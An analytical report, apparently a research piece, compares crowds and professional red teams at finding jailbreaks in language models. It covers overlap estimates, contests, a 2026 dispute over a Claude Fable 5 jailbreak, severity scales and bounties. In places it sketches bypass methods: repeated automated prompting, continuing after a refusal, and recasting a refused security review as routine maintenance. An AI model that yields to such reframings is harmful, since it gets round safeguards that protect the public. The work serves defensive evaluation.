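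Hours of expert time are also becoming harder to interpret, because an hour might now include a handful of attempts or several thousand. In another attack that The New York Times describes, the Institute's testers used an algorithm to send a model thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoids the problem by measuring what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak, a price that can cover both labour and computing.

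These figures measure different things, so they don't show that one expert is over a thousand times faster than a crowd. The seven hours is the time taken by a specialist who succeeded, while the 10,000 hours in Anthropic's public test include the time of everyone who failed. The Institute also tested different systems, sometimes with help from the developers that ordinary users don't get.

A longer search also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has few flaws left. In the three-flaw example, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to find a flaw. If the developer repairs the common one, the average rises to about 9,900. A 40-fold increase in expert time could likewise come from fixing a few well-known weaknesses.

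Professional campaigns can be much smaller than a popular public test. Reflection AI bought 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming for Beam, spread over 13 categories of harm, or about 115 hours per category if the testers divided their time evenly. In Anthropic's public test, participants spent over 10,000 hours on chemical weapons alone.

Testers would have to continue after their first success to estimate how much such a campaign has missed. They could record how much time and how many attempts each further exploit took, and whether it was a new kind or a variation on one they already had. A second exploit that took ten minutes would be much more worrying than one that took another seven hours.

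## What crowds and red teams each find and miss

Nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws, so nobody can directly count what a search has missed. But if two groups search the same model separately, the number of flaws that both find helps estimate how many they missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

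### Estimating what both groups missed

Suppose a red team finds 40 flaws and users find 60, with 12 flaws on both lists. The users therefore found 12 of the team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If the team's flaws are a fair sample, the users found about 30% of all the flaws in the model. Since they found 60, the total must be about 200. More generally, if two groups find $A$ and $B$ flaws and have $C$ in common, then

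$$\text{total flaws}\approx\frac{A\times B}{C}.$$

The two groups together know of 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 flaws, which leaves about 112 of the estimated 200 undiscovered. Because the groups have only 12 flaws in common, luck has a large effect on this estimate, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265 flaws in total.

The estimate is much too low when both groups find the same easy flaws. In this invented example, a model has 1,000 flaws, of which only 50 are easy to find.

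| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| The red team finds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Users find | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Both find | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The formula gives 40 × 60 ÷ 24 = 100 flaws. The groups know of 76, so they would conclude that 24 remain, when the true number is 924. Estimating easy and hard flaws separately helps only a little. The formula correctly gives 50 easy flaws, but it gives no answer for the hard ones because the groups found none of the same ones.

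Copying also makes the estimate too low. If the red team reads the users' forum, as some professionals do, the lists will overlap more even though the model has just as many flaws. The estimate is too high when the groups look in different places. If the team asks about pathogens while users try to make the model swear, they may have only two flaws in common, and the estimate rises to 1,200.

### How often researchers find the same software flaw

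Two studies from 2017 measured this kind of overlap in ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examined a private group's collection of over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that have no public fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. According to CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

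Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures in *Taking Stock*. They counted how many high- and critical-severity flaws in four pieces of open-source software had reports from at least two separate parties. They also included medium-severity flaws for one of the four, the encryption library OpenSSL.

| Software | Flaws | Share with reports from two or more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
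| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws already held by one skilled group, which collected flaws it could use in attacks. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same flaw to the developer, including reports from the developer's own staff and automated tests. Those reports covered a wider range of flaws, and the flaws that several people find may be the easier ones to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, are consistent with this. The most severe flaws in its programs had duplicate reports 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

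Both studies probably undercount how often different people find the same flaw. People have little reason to report a flaw after the developer releases a fix, so Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only for a limited time. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it shows only when flaws became public. It would therefore not include a criminal's discovery that was kept quiet.

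In a year, the public found only about one in eighteen of the flaws that the private group of experts found, so most of the experts' work did not duplicate the public's. The same may be true of red teams and crowds of users, if the private group resembles a red team and the public resembles a crowd. The study doesn't show how many of the flaws found by the public the experts had missed, because nobody checked.

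Overlap may be greater for language models, because many different texts can exploit the same weakness and attackers don't need to find a particular line of faulty code. In the prompt injection contest, one template worked in 21 scenarios, so two groups could easily find the weakness behind it. No published study appears to have measured how often red teams and users find the same jailbreaks.

### What the public found at DEF CON

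Organisers have published results from exercises with broad participation. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, 2,244 people attacked eight models over two and a half days. They held more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that participants exchanged over 165,000 messages with the models, which came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

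The DEF CON contest had many participants, but they spent fairly little time on it in total. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. If everyone took one full session and divided the time evenly, they spent a total of about eleven hours on each task for each model. By comparison, participants in Anthropic's public test spent over 10,000 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons.

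Contestants submitted 2,702 results for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false information about geography and 45% for false legal information. The chatbots were also bad at protecting sensitive information, but contestants found it rather hard to make them break their own rules. These rates don't show how often chatbots make such errors in ordinary use, because contestants were trying to cause errors and chose which results to submit.

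Many of these findings were flaws rather than exploits, but they still matter to someone who relies on the answer. Red teams looking for dangerous misuse might never have recorded them.

Researchers at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the exercise, said that public red-teaming couldn't replace other measures (*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*, 2024). The exercise covered only text models, so it left out harms from images, audio and video.

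The 2024 event had fewer people and a narrower target than the 2023 event. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. That was more people per model than in 2023, when the average was about 280. According to Shea-Blymyer's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024), participants had to find flaws not captured by OLMo's model card, the document that describes what the model is for and how it should behave.

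A panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme paid participants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. This gave participants a reason to look for new problems instead of repeating ones the developer had already acknowledged. But the rule also defined flaws by reference to a single document, so what counted as a flaw depended on how carefully someone had written that document.

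*To Err is AI* offers lessons on how to report flaws and staff a safety programme. CSET found that a team of human judges worked through the weekend to assess every report. A larger crowd would have needed more judges. CSET also warned that software can repeat prompts for testers but can't decide which flaws they should look for.

### The US pilot and Singapore's challenge

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with the American standards agency NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios, in which participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

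A spoiler counts as an exploit if the operator meant to prevent it, even though it is trivial compared with a recipe for a weapon. Most businesses that build products on language models have rules similar to a ban on spoilers. Few can afford a specialist red team, and Kennedy and colleagues see helping these businesses as one purpose of public exercises.

The online exercise also served as a qualifying round for a red team. The organisers chose people from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference in October. These testers worked in two teams, on systems from four owners, and looked for six categories of risk. They also judged whether the categories were useful.

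Later that year, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a challenge on bias in nine countries and languages, partly online and partly in person. Kennedy and colleagues call it the first exercise of its kind to focus on the Asia-Pacific region. The challenge produced data for standard tests that the Singaporean government is developing.

Local participants who grew up with a stereotype can recognise it in an answer that looks harmless to an outsider. Kennedy and colleagues also argue that in-house teams can't cover all harms, because the testers often lack diversity and may know too much about what they are testing, and because the developer chooses the categories. They add that the common lists of risks are too general for many local settings.

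They helped to organise the exercises, however, and their short paper gives no count of the flaws found in any of the three and doesn't compare the public's finds with an in-house team's. The exercises show that governments can recruit a varied group of testers, but not that these testers found harms that professionals would have missed.

### Instructions and the subjects people test

Organisers can also influence coverage by telling people what to test. In *STAR*, a study from Google, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a model in 8,360 conversations. A program assembled each person's instructions from a template. These specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group. Testers chose the topic themselves.

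The researchers compared the subjects of these conversations with those in three other collections. One came from Anthropic's early red-teaming and another from the 2023 DEF CON exercise, both of which gave attackers more freedom. The third contained real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each collection into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each collection that fell into five of those themes.

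| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON 2023 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.2% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

Each set of attackers concentrated on different subjects. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that structured instructions give the organiser more control than open-ended ones without narrowing coverage. The evidence for control is good, because STAR's testers mostly covered the subjects named in their instructions.

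The evidence on breadth is weaker. The three most common themes made up 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so the DEF CON attackers spread their attention the most. But they weren't entirely free either, because the organisers had given them 21 topics. The collections also involved different models, dates and tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

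The last two rows show the largest gap. Ordinary advice accounted for almost a third of the conversations users flagged, but hardly any of the attackers tested it. Many flagged answers may have been useless rather than dangerous, and STAR's testers couldn't upload documents as real users can. Even so, none of the three red-teaming efforts closely matched the problems people reported from ordinary use.

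Structured testing also revealed a pattern that a looser search could easily have missed. Neither race nor gender alone made the model significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes. But when the researchers considered race and gender together, they found that the model produced stereotypes about women of colour more often than about white men. Detecting this required similar attacks on many different groups.

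They also tested whether belonging to the group under attack helps. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. But attackers from the group were no better at getting the model to break the rules. For cultural harms, a varied crowd may therefore be more useful for judging the model's answers than for eliciting harmful ones.

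### What existing collections leave out

Many researchers use a dataset of saved attacks instead of recruiting attackers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts from 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. Nineteen of them focused on single-message attacks, which leaves out anything that develops during a conversation. A study the paper cites found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

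The saved attacks can also be repetitive. One participant said that a popular dataset listed over 100 harmful actions, but most of its sentences reworded the same actions. Another found many near-duplicates in a second widely used collection. Two red teams that start from the same dataset will probably find many of the same flaws, so an overlap estimate would suggest that they had found nearly everything.

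Participants who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm. They seldom asked who would use the model or for what, and often ignored the particular risks to children and older people. Most datasets are also in English. One participant found a contradiction that a test in only one language would have missed. Asked in two languages whether using a phone for a long time would damage the participant's eyesight, the model warned sarcastically in English that harm was inevitable, but answered in Chinese that there was no need to worry.

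All 22 participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a background in computer science, and none had red-teamed with experts from other fields. Most were academics, however, and 15 were doctoral students. Company teams that employ doctors or biologists may have fewer of these gaps.

### A human contest against automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison, though it compares people with a program rather than a crowd with a red team. Over 500 people entered the study's online contest. The highest scorer won $8,000, and six others shared another $6,600. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

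In 29 scenarios, the contestants and an automated search attacked the same models with the same defences.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |

The contestants' perfect score is partly due to how many of them there were. A scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people might have tried it, whereas the program had one run. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, independent of the other runs, three runs would break about 97% of the scenarios. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

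Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke only about two more than the program did, and the other two broke fewer. Nasr and colleagues note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, which makes the individual scores hard to compare. The results support using both methods, but they don't show that a typical person is better than a program.

Existing comparisons of crowds and red teams may be out of date because AI agents now do part of the searching. Developers run agents against their own models, and attackers can use them to write and test variations of an exploit. Future comparisons will have to count computing time as well as people.

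### Strengths and gaps by type of flaw

The table brings together the evidence on five types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | What crowds offer | What red teams offer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe technical misuse | A few exceptional people, if someone sets the task and checks the answers | Experts who can judge answers, often before release | Dangers that nobody put on the list |
| Everyday and cultural harms | Local knowledge and many kinds of use | Systematic tests of chosen groups and subjects | Ordinary advice |
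| Long conversations | People who use a model for weeks | Specialists who can play a vulnerable user | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Agents in real settings | Contestants who attack simulated tools, and customers who notice accidents | Mixed teams that combine several kinds of attack | Real accounts and networks |
| Rare languages | Native speakers | Careful tests, mostly in major languages | Most of the world's languages |

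Red teams have their clearest advantage in finding exploits that allow severe technical misuse. Only four participants passed all of Anthropic's public test, even with an automated grader to check their answers. Forum users have no such grader, and they have less reason to try because most of them don't want to make chemical weapons.

Crowds are probably better at finding everyday and cultural harms, but the evidence is mostly examples. A red team can make up some of the difference by hiring people from the relevant groups, as the STAR study did. It still has to know which groups and subjects to include, while a crowd may bring up ones the organisers hadn't considered.

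There is little evidence on long conversations from either crowds or red teams. STAR's conversations averaged about 16 turns, and those at DEF CON in 2023 averaged about ten messages, which is enough to test gradual persuasion but not a relationship that lasts for months. Users do have such relationships with chatbots, but they may not notice the harm or may not want to publish the conversation.

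Red teams are better equipped than crowds to attack AI agents in realistic systems, and they have more legal freedom to do so. Contestants have still found exploits against every model tested in contests, so a crowd can do well once someone has built the test environment. Neither group can safely discover everything that might go wrong when an agent has access to real bank accounts or company networks.

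Crowds can most obviously help with attacks in rare languages, but it is easy to exaggerate how well these attacks work. When Nguyen and colleagues tested one such attack, a stricter judge rejected most of its apparent successes. A useful exercise would need native speakers to check the answers as well as write the attacks.

### An experiment with equal effort

No published study appears to have compared a crowd and a red team working on the same model with equal effort. Researchers could run this comparison on a private copy of a model that nobody outside the developer had used, so that neither side started with known exploits. The developer would leave the model unchanged until the experiment ended.

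A simple version would give each group 1,200 hours:

| Group | People | Hours each | Can members share exploits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team with a brief | 30 professionals | 40 | Yes |
| Red team without a brief | 30 professionals | 40 | Yes |
| Connected crowd | 600 volunteers | 2 on average | Yes |
| Isolated crowd | 600 volunteers | 2 on average | No |

The researchers would randomly assign professionals to the two red teams and volunteers to the two crowds. Comparing the red teams would show whether the brief helps or narrows the search, and comparing the crowds would show whether sharing leads to better exploits or just more copies. Volunteers could spend as long as they liked, as forum users do, until their group had used its hours. Everyone would have the same access to the model, and each group would have the same budget for AI agents.

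A few gifted people can account for most of a crowd's success, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several groups of each kind. To avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, they could replace real weapons information with harmless secrets protected by the same safeguards.

To compare user communities with red teams, researchers would log every attempt, including failures, and retest each successful exploit many times. Judges who didn't know which group had found an exploit would rate its severity. To decide whether two exploits relied on the same flaw, the developer could repair one and see whether the other still worked. This test is imperfect because a broad repair can stop several unrelated exploits, but it is better than comparing the exploits' wording.

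Finally, the developer could plant perhaps 50 known flaws in the model, ten of each type in the earlier table, with a range of difficulty. The researchers could then measure the share of planted flaws each group found instead of estimating it. Planted flaws might be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the researchers would report results for each kind separately. They could also apply the overlap formula to the planted flaws and see how far its answer was from 50.

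## Which finds count, and whether they reach developers: the Fable 5 dispute

Judges in such an experiment would have to agree on how severe each exploit is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the American government disagreed so sharply about one exploit that Claude Fable 5 went offline for two and a half weeks.

### Tests before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safety classifiers passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

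At launch, Anthropic reported that testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them.

A thousand hours of searching without finding a universal jailbreak is only moderate evidence of safety. A group that needs 1,000 hours on average to find one still has about a 37% chance of finding none in that time.

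The UK AI Security Institute got further than the bounty hunters. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

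On June 12, Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Whether that was true depends on how many tasks a method has to unblock to count as universal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concluded more cautiously that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

### Pliny's announcement

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to do it. Pliny published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's hidden instructions.

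Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. According to the company, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

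Both sides could be right, because they defined "jailbreak" differently. Getting a model to continue after a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic counted only methods that get past its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon.

People who saw the screenshots had little chance of settling the matter themselves, because most couldn't judge whether an answer about chemistry was dangerous or be sure which model had written it. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so it may have written some of the answers, though Anthropic did not say so.

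### The Amazon report

A different find led to the suspension. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on the evening of June 11 and shared a report saying its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

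On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it.

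The letter imposed export controls, which governments normally use to restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. They barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

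Few outsiders could read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read it and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but agreed to routine maintenance of the same code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

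Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How serious was it?

The government's public case was short. CNAS reports that officials described the find as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". Sources told Axios that the find gave access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An official added that other companies' models did not pose the same threat, because none was more capable than Mythos.

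Part of the complaint was about how Anthropic responded to the find. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed it as isolated, and that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic set out its case the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over finds like these, no leading developer could release anything new.

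Anthropic later tested this more thoroughly and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the method could do with harder targets. A method that gets Fable 5 to find simple flaws might also get it to find difficult ones that Haiku 4.5 would miss. Checking this would require using the method on difficult code and comparing Fable 5 with weaker models, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

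The exploit demonstration is the hardest part to classify. Moussouris describes scripts that test repairs, while Anthropic describes code that shows how to exploit a flaw. These may be the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop, and an attacker could run the same script. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, so this one result seems to go beyond routine defensive work. The company's best reply is that many weaker models could produce it too.

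Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner doubted the government's motives because the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

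The dispute only partly fits the division between user communities and professional red teams. Pliny fits the picture of a user who attacks models independently and shares the results. Amazon's researchers were professionals, but they worked for another company, and Anthropic had not appointed them as a red team. According to Moussouris, their method didn't require exceptional skill. Amazon's ability to reach senior officials probably mattered more than skill to what followed.

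### Eleven old jailbreaks

Another outside group, the company 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests its collection of known ones on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, but only 11 on Fable 5.

The suspension cut the test of Fable 5 short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Hall doesn't say how large the collection was or how much of it 0DIN had tried, so some of the drop from 91 may be due to tests that 0DIN didn't run.

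The comparison also favours newer models, because known jailbreaks are methods that worked on earlier models and developers have had time to defend against them. The falling count is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has been blocking old exploits, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to find new ones.

The eleven successes and the outside partner's finding that 30 public techniques all failed can both be true. The partner tested only requests about cyberattacks, for which Fable 5 has special classifiers. Hall doesn't report what 0DIN asked for, and the same technique might work on a less protected subject.

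Hall also does not explain how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak had worked. Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 automatically with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least two of three AI judges confirmed it, and a looser standard would produce a higher count.

0DIN has a commercial interest because it sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, and Hall's article advertises it. Hall attributes the suspension to Pliny's announcement, but Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report, and Axios's account of the calls to the White House supports Anthropic's explanation.

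### A scale for severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
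| Breadth: how many different tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

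The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

In one hypothetical case, thousands of forum users upvote a role-play jailbreak that makes a model explain textbook attacks in the voice of a pirate. In another, three people work for weeks and discover a method that gets the model to find serious flaws that no other available tool can detect in widely used software. They tell nobody about it.

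| | Pirate jailbreak | Secret method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | High | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Low |
| Discoverability | High | Low |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and reviewers could raise it |

The pirate jailbreak would score high on three axes, but those scores don't count because it gives attackers nothing new. The secret method scores low on two axes, which could make its total misleadingly small. Anthropic's rules partly address this by letting reviewers raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

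*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

A jailbreak's level can change even if the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today wouldn't help them because every security scanner can detect it. By the same logic, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the results in Amazon's report should be rated CJS-0.

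That result suits Anthropic, which is one reason for someone else to maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale run by the companies it assesses will lack credibility, and suggests moving it to an independent security body such as OWASP. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations often decided what to repair first by that score alone, although it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

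CNAS proposes four different criteria for judging a jailbreak: how many subjects it works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks as well as single replies, how dangerous the output is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before the government decides what to do.

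0DIN already uses a third scale, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It scores jailbreaks out of ten for their effect across models and vendors, their flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output. The first criterion carries 40% of the weight, so a jailbreak that works on every company's chatbot could get four points for that alone. Anthropic's scale gives no credit for working on other companies' models, and the capability gain falls if those models provide the same help.

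### Counting finds and weighing them

A severity scale can reverse the ranking of two searches. Suppose a crowd reports 60 jailbreaks and a red team reports six. Suppose also that a CJS-0 find scores zero, a CJS-1 find scores one point, and each further level scores five times as much as the one before.

| | CJS-0 | CJS-1 | CJS-2 | CJS-3 | Total finds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 50 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 18 |
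| Red team | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 42 |

The crowd has ten times as many finds, but the red team has more than twice as many points. Most of the team's points come from one jailbreak. If each level were worth only twice as much as the last, both groups would have 12 points. Anthropic says "several times" without giving a number, so anyone who compares searches this way should try more than one multiplier.

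The crowd could also overtake the team with a single CJS-4 jailbreak, which is worth 125 points if each level is worth five times the one below. This is realistic, since one team in Anthropic's 2025 public test passed every question with a universal jailbreak. A crowd's points may depend almost entirely on whether it includes a team like that.

Discoverability also skews this comparison. A jailbreak scores higher on that axis once someone posts it publicly, so a crowd that publishes its finds would outscore a red team that found the same ones and kept them secret. Developers have good reason to treat public jailbreaks as more urgent, but a researcher comparing how well the two groups search should leave this axis out.

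### What bounties pay for

A severe find helps developers only if they hear about it. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

The public test in February 2025 paid more. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant who passed all the questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first who did so with several. The four successful teams received $55,000 in total.

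These offers give people a reason to report the broadest jailbreaks. Someone who finds a narrow but dangerous exploit may get nothing, although Anthropic's scale could rate that exploit as serious. A user who has made a chatbot swear is even less likely to qualify. Developers probably don't want to pay for thousands of such reports, but unpaid users have little reason to write them, and the method that made the chatbot swear might also produce more harmful output.

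Users also have to find the right programme. Anthropic's general bounty on HackerOne covers the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from this bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

After the dispute, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme specifically for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. It also promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the programme's results. The most useful figures would be the number of valid reports, how many were new to the company, and how long each fix took.

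Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak by September. This doesn't show how many less serious jailbreaks people had reported.

### Secrecy, fame and legal risk

Some users don't want developers to know about the jailbreaks they find, because a report usually leads to a patch and they want to keep using them. Some members of private Discord groups stayed quiet for this reason in 2023.

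Others want attention, like several of the users Inie and colleagues interviewed. Pliny's announcement reached Anthropic quickly, and the company examined the examples. But a public announcement also reaches people who want to misuse the method. Posting screenshots without the full method reduces that danger but makes the claim harder to check.

Developers can also find exploits that nobody reports. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks, so a user may reveal an exploit by using it. Anthropic still has to recognise the exploit in its records, which is harder if its automated systems missed the method the first time.

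Fear of punishment can keep even well-meaning researchers silent. Testing a safeguard often means sending requests that a developer's terms forbid, and the developer may close the account or threaten legal action. Under the rules of its general bounty, Anthropic will normally presume that researchers who follow its policy are acting in good faith, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are.

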